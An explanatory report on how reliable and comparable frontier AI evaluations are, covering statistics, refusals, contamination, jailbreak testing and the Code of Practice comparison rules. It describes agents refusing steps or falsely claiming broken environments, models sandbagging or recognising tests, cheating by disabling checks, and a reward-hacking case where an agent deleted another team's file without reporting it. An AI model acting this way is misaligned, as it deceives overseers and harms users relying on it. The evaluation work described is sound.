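The Code lists large enough samples and tests of statistical significance among the ways to show internal validity, but it gives no minimum number of tasks. Suppose a model solves 20 of the 40 tasks in a benchmark. Its success rate, *p*, is 0.5. If the tasks are like a random sample from a much larger collection of similar ones, the standard error measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the rate for the whole collection:

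standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the model may be able to solve anywhere from roughly 34% to 66% of such tasks. If the provider had set its danger level at 60%, it could not tell from this result whether the model was above or below that level.

To narrow the interval to 5 points either way, the benchmark would need about 384 tasks (1.96² × 0.25/0.05²). Cybench has 40, METR's January suite has 228 and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322.

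The simple formula is unreliable for very high or low scores. If the model solves none of the 40 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the result were certain. The Wilson interval, a better method for such cases, gives an upper limit of about 9%. The difference matters because providers rely on low scores to rule out dangers. Inspect offers an interval suited to small samples and extreme scores, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page, but the user has to select it.

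Running the same 40 tasks ten times produces 400 results, more than the 384 in the calculation, but those results are not independent. If the model always solves one task and always fails another, nine more attempts at each add no information about the wider collection.

The uncertainty has two sources. *V* is how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks, and *W* is how much its results vary between attempts at the same task, on average. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each:

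standard error = √(*V*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*))

More attempts reduce only the second term. Suppose the model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest, which is close to what METR found for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon. Then *V* is about 0.167 and *W* is about 0.083.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error | 95% interval around 50% |
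|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, one attempt each | 40 | 7.9 points | ±15.5 points |
| 40 tasks, ten attempts each | 400 | 6.6 points | ±13.0 points |
| 400 tasks, one attempt each | 400 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points |

Running the same tasks ten times as often narrows the interval only slightly. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would still be about 6.5 points. An evaluator who entered all 400 runs into the simple formula would report ±4.9 points instead of the correct ±13.

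Evaluation tools handle repeated attempts differently. Inspect averages the attempts at each task before combining the tasks, according to *Best Practices for Evaluations*, so it correctly treats the repeated test as 40 results. EleutherAI's harness uses only the first attempt unless the user changes the setting, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *scoring and metrics*. A user who ran ten attempts at each task with that default would pay for nine that don't count toward the score.

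Repeated attempts still help show how reliably the model solves a particular task, or whether an attacker who keeps trying would eventually succeed. They are also enough to measure the model's performance on those exact 40 tasks, though that is rarely what a regulator wants to know.

Different tasks can also be too similar to count as independent. Cybench takes its 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, and tasks from the same competition may require related skills. Inspect can calculate "clustered" standard errors, which account for such groups, if the user specifies which tasks belong together, but with only four groups the correction would be rough.

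### Refusals and broken tools

None of these formulas account for a faulty test. A missing program can lower a measured success rate from 70% to 50%, and a larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. The Code therefore lists detailed inspection of "trajectories", the step-by-step records of a model's work, as one way to show internal validity.

Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, METR and the US government's AI testing centre, give a realistic example. They ran each of Cybench's 40 tasks ten times in Inspect, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run and no limit on time or the number of actions. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the failed runs, they found the agent had sometimes refused to take important steps, often on the grounds that they were too dangerous, or had stopped halfway.

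The researchers first searched the logs for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. They then had a language model read each log and sort it into one of four categories, from an honest attempt to a persistent refusal. Some models never openly refused but abandoned the task, asserting that it was impossible or that the environment was broken, so the researchers widened their definition of refusal to include this.

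The automatic labels matched human labels 99% of the time, although the paper is inconsistent about which model produced the automatic ones. The paper is mainly a guide to method, and it does not calculate how much higher the scores would have been without the refusals.

Inspect's default scoring can hide this problem. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, a refusal that the software detects scores zero and stays in the total, like a wrong answer. Inspect can label refusals and wrong answers differently, but by default it drops the label when it averages the attempts at each task. Users can switch on a warning for refusals or have Inspect mark the run as failed.

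Suppose in the earlier example the model solved 20 tasks, failed 12 after a real attempt, and refused 8. The reported score is 50%. Leaving out the refusals gives 20 out of 32, or 62.5%, but the refused tasks may have been unusually easy or hard. If the model could have solved all of them, its score would have been 70%. The evaluator can find out by running those eight tasks again on a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. The original 50% is still the right figure for what an ordinary user could get the model to do.

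Broken environments are often easier to spot. Messages such as "command not found" or "permission denied", or a connection that times out, suggest that the evaluator forgot to install a program or set up the network badly. But a model can also cause these errors by mistyping a command or trying to use a tool it was never meant to have. In an example on the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* page, the model failed its first attempt at a task because it had trouble writing a correct tool call. Comparing all the attempts at a task helps to separate such mistakes from faults in the test.

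Scores can also be too high because the model cheats. It may find a solution file left in the sandbox, look up the answer online or switch off the checks it is supposed to pass. Warning signs include success after very few steps, or success on hard tasks but failure on easy ones. Evaluators can block internet access when the task doesn't need it, and use software to search the logs for cheating.

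Such searches can fail too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends checking automatic labels against human ones on logs the evaluator did not use to develop the search. The logs must also be complete. Without the full instructions, nobody can tell whether an agent that took an unusual route was cheating or doing what it was asked. If the behaviour is rare and serious, such as deleting a database, the search should be broad enough to catch nearly every case, even if it produces false alarms.

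Reading logs can improve the benchmark itself as well as an individual result. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used automatic and manual log analysis to find faults in CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research, and released a corrected version with 39 tasks. A provider that uses an old version of a benchmark may therefore repeat known errors.

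### Too few tokens

A model that runs out of tokens scores zero, just like one that tried everything and failed. The log shows whether a run ended at the token limit, possibly while the model was still making progress. If many runs end this way, that is a reason to raise the limit and run those tasks again.

The right limit depends on the purpose of the test. A fixed limit, such as the one in AISI's cyber time-horizon suite, works for tracking progress, but a provider trying to rule out a danger should set the limit by what a misuser could afford. The provider could also test at several limits. If the success rate is still rising at the highest one, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

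An agent that repeats the same failed command for hours may reach any limit without getting closer to the answer. More tokens would not help it much, but a better scaffold might.

### Test data in training

*Contamination* means that a model has seen a test's tasks or answers in training, so its score partly measures memory. Cybench is especially vulnerable to contamination because its tasks come from competitions whose participants often publish their solutions. NAAIMES warns that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores above what the model would get on unfamiliar tasks.

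Logs are a weaker safeguard here. They reveal when a model outputs a memorised flag without doing any work, but a model that has memorised the right approach may go through all the steps and produce a convincing log. The training data is better evidence, but usually only the provider has it.

The Code's examples of good practice include keeping test data separate from training data and respecting "canary strings", unique sequences of characters that benchmark authors place in their files so that developers can find and remove them from training data. The strings do not help when someone copies a question into a blog post without the string. A provider can also search for the questions themselves, test the model on new or private tasks, or reword the old ones, as the Systemic Risk Index does. But rewording the questions only detects memorization of the exact words, and a model could still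 have memorized how to solve the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It may deliberately underperform on capability tests (sandbagging) or behave better on propensity tests than it would elsewhere.

A test can accidentally include clues that the model is being evaluated. Dubois and colleagues note that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, displayed error messages containing the full path to its files, including a folder called "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only later. In their own Cybench runs, Dubois and colleagues did not tell the models that they were being evaluated, but a request to find a hidden flag is a fairly strong hint.

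The 2026 guidance treats test recognition as a real problem with no established solution. Evaluators can search the logs for words such as "test" or "scenario" and for remarks about the purpose of the exercise. NAAIMES recommends reporting any such remarks with the results and discussing how they might have affected the results. But a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one, and measuring this unspoken awareness remains an open research problem. Dubois and colleagues also list how best to detect it from logs as an open question.

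The evaluator can remove obvious clues that the model is being tested, use more realistic tasks, and compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in normal use. Still, a provider should be cautious about basing a safety claim mainly on good test behaviour, especially if the logs show that the model often identified tasks as possible tests.

### Recording how the test differs from real use

Test recognition and artificial environments are both threats to external validity. The Code suggests documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world. For the hacking task in Inspect, the differences would include the lack of defenders, the certainty that a solution exists, and the instruction to look for a string in a known format.

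Each difference between the test and a real attack can bias the result in a particular direction. Having no defenders makes the task easier, while a tight message limit makes it harder. Recording these differences and their effects helps the AI Office judge how far to trust the result, though it does not make the test more realistic.

### Attacking the safeguards

Capability tests should normally run on a version of the model with few or no safeguards. If that version turns out to be dangerous, the case for releasing the model may depend on its safeguards, and the provider has to test those too. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the case depends on the safeguards, the more effort the provider must put into testing them. A provider whose model cannot help with a weapon needs less evidence that its refusals work than one whose model could help but has a filter to prevent it.

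These tests must include adversarial pressure. In *jailbreaking*, someone writes prompts that trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. In a *fine-tuning attack*, someone trains the model further so that it stops refusing. The provider must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people have already got round them, and how likely they are to become less effective, since new attacks may get past a filter that stops current ones.

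Public lists of jailbreaks are easy to run, but resisting them is weak evidence of robustness on its own, because developers can train their models against those exact prompts. Skilled people who adapt their approach as they go provide a harder test. Inspect can run and record their attempts, but the strength of the test still depends on their skill.

Small samples are especially misleading here. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A test with 40 attempts would find no failures about two times in three (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67), but an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A perfect score on 40 jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard would stop a persistent attacker, unless the provider also detects and blocks people who keep trying.

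### Making the result repeatable

The Code lists several ways to show that a test is reproducible. An independent party can repeat or review the test. The provider can securely give the AI Office enough of the data, code, environment and elicitation methods to check the test, even if it is a biological or cyber test that the provider could not safely publish. The provider can also use public tools, technical standards and publicly available model interfaces.

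A benchmark's name and a score are not enough to repeat a run. NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of the model's work and of any automatic grader, along with the model version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the code, and all the settings and prompts. Evaluators should label each log by purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the final one. They should also record the settings they discarded, because these show how hard they tried.

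Inspect collects much of this automatically, but by default it keeps the raw exchange with the model's API only for the first few calls and for errors. A provider that wants the complete exchange has to turn on full logging before the run. The complete record may matter if the provider later changes or withdraws the model, since nobody could then repeat the test and the log would be the best remaining evidence.

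Inspect also has a command that resumes an interrupted run from its log. The command runs whatever code the log names, so AISI advises using it only with logs from a trusted source. An AI Office engineer who receives a log from a provider should therefore read the code first and preferably run it on an isolated computer.

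## Why developers' results are hard to compare

A provider can record every setting of a test and still produce a result that can't safely be compared with another company's. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gave results for ExploitBench, a public cyber benchmark. Mythos 5.1 had produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% on the same benchmark. Anthropic counted successful runs, while OpenAI gave credit for the best progress across five attempts at each task, so the scores don't show that OpenAI's model was nearly twice as good.

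### How much the settings can change a score

Developers who run a benchmark of the same name can differ in at least nine choices. The examples below come from the two system cards, OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, an experiment on hardware limits.

| Choice | Model and test | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
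| Task set and version | Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer): official offline subset, or the August release with extra fixes | 70.2% or 75.4% | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Prompt | Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench: without or with reminders to keep trying | 11.80 or 12.61 out of 16 | Anthropic |
| Scaffold and tools | Fable 5.1 on Chartography (reading charts): without or with tools | 42.6% or 86.2% | Anthropic |
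| Token or time budget | GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer version of ExploitBench: 300 turns, or looser limits | 5.5% or 11.5% | OpenAI |
| Number of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench (working out how a program functions without its source code): one attempt, or any of four | 55.9% or 68.7% | OpenAI |
| Safeguards | The same model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks): as Fable 5.1 with more safeguards, or as Mythos 5.1 with fewer | 55.8% or 60.9% | Anthropic |
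| Grading | Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional (medical questions): OpenAI's procedure or Anthropic's | 58.1% or 62.1% | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| Refusals | GPT-6 Astra on TroubleshootingBench (errors in laboratory work): before or after adjusting for refusals | 48.4% or 63.5% | OpenAI |
| Hardware | A Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0: strict limits on memory and processors, or none | 6 points higher without limits | Anthropic |

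The OSWorld and HealthBench rows compare two companies' entire procedures, so other differences may have contributed to those gaps. Several effects in the table are larger than the gap between leading models on the same tests.

### Tasks, prompts and tools

Developers often have good reasons to change a benchmark. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild an existing program, because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. It also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark and reports the result under a new name, CritPT-Corrected. Such changes improve internal validity, but the scores are no longer comparable with those of developers who kept the faulty tasks.

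Developers sometimes run only part of a benchmark for practical reasons. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the company's April system card. The model scored 100% on those tasks, so its score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%.

Benchmark maintainers also change their benchmarks. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced another cyber benchmark, describes 898 tasks, but Anthropic and OpenAI both ran 869. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench recalibrates the time, memory and processing power for each task, fixes some tasks and drops saturated ones. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists 66 tasks, down from 74, with 20 revised. Dropping easy tasks lowers scores. Leaving the revisions aside, a model that solved 45 of the old 74 tasks (61%), including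 all eight that were dropped, would now score 37 out of 66 (56%).

A few sentences in the prompt can affect which of two closely matched models scores higher. FrontierCode tests whether a model can write code that a project's maintainers would accept, and it fails any solution that changes files outside the task. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced such changes, but it ran Fable 5.1 without that instruction for its reported score of 63.6%. OpenAI reported 64.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which it had told to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. OpenAI says this message resembles one in its coding product and was not optimised for the test. Both choices are defensible, because Anthropic's is closer to the official test and OpenAI's is closer to how its customers use the model. But the message alone could account for GPT-6 Astra's 0.9-point lead.

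Scaffolds and tools usually have larger effects. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports each result for a model paired with an agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, because the agent can affect performance. The format of the material also matters. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, Databricks gave Claude Fable 5 the pages as images and measured 57.9%. Anthropic gave the version of the model with fewer safeguards the extracted text, and it scored 67.1%.

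The effect of tools varies too much from test to test for a standard correction to make scores with and without tools comparable. Tools doubled Fable 5.1's score on charts but made almost no difference on GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, where the model scored 85.4% without tools and 85.1% with them.

### Budgets, safeguards and graders

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in the table, 5.5%, comes from a version of ExploitBench that OpenAI built from 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all from June to August 2026. OpenAI calls the score "an artifact" of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which real customers would not face. OpenAI's main results table still lists it beside GPT-6 Astra's 39.0%, which makes Astra look seven times better. Sol scored 11.5% under looser limits, and Astra's score is a little over three times that.

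More effort usually raises scores, but not always. Fable 5.1's score on CursorBench, another coding test, rises from 68.0% at medium effort to 73.4% at the maximum. Its FrontierCode score peaks at medium effort, because at higher settings the model makes more small, unrequested changes. Anthropic generally reports results at maximum effort, while OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort. Choosing the highest score favours results that are high by chance. If five effort levels were equally good, and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

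A ranking can depend on which version of a model is tested. OpenAI's announcement compares GPT-6 Astra's 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with Fable 5.1's 55.8%. Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%, which would have put it ahead of Astra. On most interfaces, an older model takes over when Fable 5.1's safety filters flag a request, so part of a score for Fable 5.1 may come from the older model. In one of Anthropic's tests on ProgramBench, another model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs, but fewer than 1% of all turns.

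For ExploitGym, the scores that OpenAI lists under the name Fable come from Mythos, as a footnote explains. Using Mythos makes the comparison fairer because OpenAI had also switched off its own production safeguards. But someone who copied only the table would overestimate what the general public can do with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards keep its performance on cyber tasks close to that of the older Claude Opus 4.8.

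Refusals cause a similar problem in biology. GPT-6 Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench rises from 48.44 to 63.46 when adjusted for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the benchmark's questions (1 − 48.44/63.46). SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves out refused questions, so the 57.8% it reported on the Virology Capabilities Test is not comparable with a score that counts refusals as wrong answers.

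The grader can have an even larger effect. The original paper on DRACO, a test of research reports, found that changing the grading model could shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stayed the same. A stable ranking helps only if the same grader has marked every model, and Anthropic had to use a different grader from the paper's because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available. By the companies' own figures, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 are practically tied on HealthBench Professional, at 63.4% and 63.3%. When OpenAI tested both models using its own procedure, Fable 5 scored 60.9%.

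A model's score also depends on the scoring rule. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable 5.1 met 91% of the individual criteria but met every criterion on only 19% of the tasks. Either figure could appear in a table as the model's score.

### Hardware and chance

Each task in Terminal-Bench runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match those on the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed them briefly.

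Anthropic ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six hardware settings, from strict limits to none. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, since most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. The results therefore favour models that write economical code when limits are strict and models that use resource-heavy tools well when limits are generous.

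The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks that need less memory. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such tests unless the developers have documented and matched their set-ups. The resources for Terminal-Bench 4.0 were set using Anthropic's method, so the 6-point effect from version 2.0 probably overstates the problem in version 4.0.

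A model's score also varies when the same test is repeated under the same conditions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 runs on a version of SWE-bench, with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with random sampling turned off. An improvement of two or three points from one model to another could therefore be noise.

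Published error margins do not always make results comparable, because developers can calculate them differently even within one document. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.5 to 4.5 points for a related science benchmark with nearly the same number of tasks and runs. The smaller figures match the result of the simple formula if all 660 or 990 runs are treated as independent, but repeated runs of the same 66 tasks are not independent. The larger figures seem to account for how much the tasks differ.

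### Counting attempts

Suppose model A succeeds 30% of the time on each attempt. Its developer allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83, or 83%

Another developer reports that model B solves 50% of the tasks on a single attempt. Model A appears far ahead, although it is the weaker model. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, B would reach about 97% with five attempts (1 − 0.5^5).

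The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that failing once says nothing about the next try, and that every task is equally hard, so that A has a 30% chance on each. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. The same average of 30% can then lead to very different results:

| Model A's chance of success on each attempt | Tasks solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 83% |
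| 60% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 49% |
| 100% on three tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 30% |

If the attempts at each task are independent, the figure can be at most 83%, and any variation in difficulty between tasks lowers it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% on SRE-Bench with one attempt per task. The simple formula predicts 96% for four attempts, but the model reached only 68.7%, because more attempts did little for the tasks that were hardest for it.

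Readers cannot convert the share of tasks a model solved at least once into its average success rate, or the reverse, without the results for each task. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of long cyber operations, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. OpenAI reports both figures, which is more useful than either alone.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend also reporting how often a model succeeds on every attempt. Model A, which has a 30% chance of success on each task, would succeed on all five attempts only 0.2% of the time. This stricter measure suits risk scenarios in which the user cannot tell whether an answer is correct, and so whether to try again, such as a novice asking for a laboratory protocol.

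### Two system cards, setting by setting

The September cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are a good case for comparison because they appeared in the same week and both companies ran the same two public cyber tests without safeguards. *ExploitBench* (2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and awards up to 16 "flags" for each, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must turn these into a working exploit that retrieves a secret, with no partial credit.

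| Setting | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench** | | |
| Scaffold | The benchmark authors' own | OpenAI's internal infrastructure |
| Budget | 300 turns | Several levels of reasoning effort |
| Attempts | Five per flaw, both with and without reminders to keep trying | Five per flaw |
| Scoring | Average flags per attempt; number of complete exploits | All flags captured across the five attempts; full credit if any attempt runs the attacker's code |
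| Result | 11.80 flags, or 12.61 with reminders; 222 exploits in 410 runs | 100% |
| **ExploitGym** | | |
| Tasks | 869 | 869, in an updated offline version |
| Limit | Two hours or six hours | A token limit but no time limit |
| Judge of whether the exploit used the right flaw | The model under test | An AI agent |
| Result | 30.4%, as listed by OpenAI | 42.4% |

Under OpenAI's scoring of ExploitBench, each flaw would earn at least as much credit as the model's average attempt at it. Anthropic reports an average of 11.80 flags out of 16 for Mythos 5.1, so the model would have scored between 74% and 100% on OpenAI's measure. GPT-6 Astra's lead on that measure is therefore between 0 and 26 points. Anthropic also reports a percentage of flags under almost the same name as OpenAI's ("Cap%" and "Cap Percent"), but bases it on three randomly chosen attempts instead of all five.

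Astra's perfect score should also be read with some caution because OpenAI suspects the model remembered old flaws from its training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to run its code. Its 39.0% on the newer version is probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar flaws. However, that figure counts only complete exploits, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a complete exploit.

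A reader can conclude more from ExploitGym. It has 869 tasks, so the sampling error on the 12-point gap is only about ±4.5 points, and chance is unlikely to explain it. The different limits could explain part of the gap. OpenAI reports that the official six-hour limit makes little difference to its models because they are fast, but this does not show that Mythos 5.1 had enough time. The judges could also contribute, since a model that checks its own exploits might be too lenient or too strict. Astra is probably better at this task, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.4% and 30.3%, which is too close to rank them.

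Results can agree well when the set-up is the same. Using Claude Code, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8% for the model with the same tool. For Fable 5, the two figures are 42.0% and 44.5%.

Readers often have to look in several places to find out whether developers' set-ups match. OpenAI puts many settings in footnotes to its announcement and others in its system card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card has a column of notes beside the scores, but the methodology details are on a separate page.

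### When lower scores reduce a provider's duties

Comparisons between models have legal weight under the "similarly safe or safer" rule in Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A new model that scores no higher than a safe reference model, within a negligible margin of error, and meets the rule's other conditions is exempt from independent external evaluation for the risk in question. The rule also reduces the signatory's other duties:

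- After release, it does not have to give independent evaluators free access to the model to study that risk.
- It can skip the six-monthly updates of the Model Report if the model qualifies for every systemic risk it has identified.
- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

The signatory must justify its use of the rule in the Model Report, so the AI Office can examine the comparison.

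The scores on *all* the relevant benchmarks must be no higher, although the signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. In OpenAI's biology results, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on predicting which viral shells would assemble properly (0.528 against 0.529) and on a test of knowledge about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%), but higher on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function (0.40 against 0.30). A signatory that wanted to use the rule with results like these would have to explain why the gain on the protein test could be disregarded.

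Some margin of error is unavoidable. If a provider compared two equally capable models on five independent benchmarks, the new one would have only about a 3% chance (0.5^5, ignoring ties) of scoring no higher on any of them. However, the Code does not define "negligible", and most benchmarks are too small to detect a modest difference.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the new model solves 62 of 100 tasks and the reference model solves 60. The difference is 2 points. If the two results are independent, their uncertainties combine:

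standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 points

The 95% confidence interval is about ±13.5 points. The new model could be 11.5 points worse than the reference model or 15.5 points better.

The Code's safety margin for measurement errors has to be "sufficiently wide", which suggests that the provider should look at the upper end of the interval. That end is a possible increase of 15.5 points, which is hard to call negligible. Counting the new model as no more capable because the difference is not statistically significant would reward weak testing. With only ten tasks, even a large difference would rarely be significant, so almost any model could pass.

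Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would require testing each model on about 2,030 tasks (1.96² × 0.4756/0.03², where 0.4756 is the sum of the two products in the formula above). ExploitGym and CyberGym both have fewer tasks than that. WMDP has enough, but it is too close to saturation for the comparison to mean much.

Comparing the models task by task can reduce the number. When both models attempt the same 100 tasks, the ones they both solve or both fail add nothing to the difference between them. Suppose they both solve 55 and both fail 33, the new model alone solves 7, and the reference model alone solves 5. The totals are still 62 and 60. If *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one model solves, and *n* is the total:

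standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n* = √(12 − 0.04)/100 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The interval shrinks to about ±6.8 points. With the same pattern of results, about 510 tasks would be enough for ±3 points. The gain from pairing depends on how similar the models' results are. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48 tasks out of 100, and pairing would not help. A new version of an existing model will often succeed and fail on much the same tasks as the old one, so pairing suits the rule well. But it requires the reference model's result on every task, which companies rarely publish.

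Adding tasks does not help if the test settings hold back the new model. If a more capable model needs more turns than its predecessor, a turn limit like the one that halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score could make the two look equal. Stronger refusals in the new model could have the same effect. A fair comparison requires the same tasks, grader and hardware for both models, and a budget large enough for each.

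### Which models can serve as the reference

The Code limits which models a provider can use for the comparison. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment, with its Model Report already submitted to the AI Office. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The signatory also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes a signatory has this for its own models, and for any other model where it has all the information, including the parameters, needed to carry out the full assessment itself. In practice, this largely limits the rule to a signatory's own models and well-documented models whose parameters anyone can download. Even a downloadable model may not qualify if its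 developer released it after July 2025 and never sent the AI Office a Model Report.

A provider therefore can't usually avoid external testing by citing a competitor's higher score in a system card. The rule is likely to be most useful for smaller or cheaper versions of a model that the same company has already assessed. Comparing those versions avoids many of the problems in comparing different developers' results, because one company controls both tests and can rerun them under identical conditions.

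Another rule in the Code depends on comparing different developers' models. Signatories do not have to follow the Code's commitment on protecting a model from theft and unauthorised access if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with downloadable parameters. The commitment does not specify benchmarks or a margin of error for this comparison. A signatory can at least download the open model and run both models under the same settings, which it could not do with a competitor's closed model.

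## Ways to make results comparable

Running two models under the same settings is the most direct way to compare them, and an independent tester can do it for dozens of models. Other methods let testers work separately and still produce roughly comparable results. Some of these methods make scores more comparable but less useful for assessing risk.

### One tester for every model

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, publishes the settings it uses, and lets readers open the logs for most of these benchmarks. It blocks automated programs from the log viewer to make the questions less likely to end up in training data. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows the logs for only ten public questions. It keeps the rest secret to protect the test, so outsiders can check less of the results.

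Using one tester doesn't make conditions completely equal. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at the companies that host models as the biggest source of evaluation errors. A tester may send every model the same prompt but reach each one through a different service, and an unreliable service can make a good model look weak. Using one tester also doesn't fix faults in the test itself. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of FrontierMath's original version.

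These tests also provide little information about the Code's four specified risks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in late 2025, the benchmarks Epoch AI ran itself covered mathematics, science and programming.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tests for behaviour closer to those risks. It launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tasks and keep them private. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, here meaning that an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then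 finished without reporting it.

The results below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
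| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance, but the order at the top is less certain. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. If Gray Swan added one scenario in which Astra always cheated and the two Claude models never did, Astra's rate would rise to 4.6% and it would rank behind both.

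Gray Swan is a security company, so it benefits commercially when businesses worry about unsafe models. The tracker's changelog also mentions a result for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", which suggests that the company tests its own branded version of an Nvidia model alongside other developers' models. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but readers cannot inspect the private tasks for bias.

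The company also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models. In November, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to get past the models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Hiding the names stops participants from choosing targets by reputation. They may still give up sooner on a model that seems difficult, so some models may face less persistent attacks than others.

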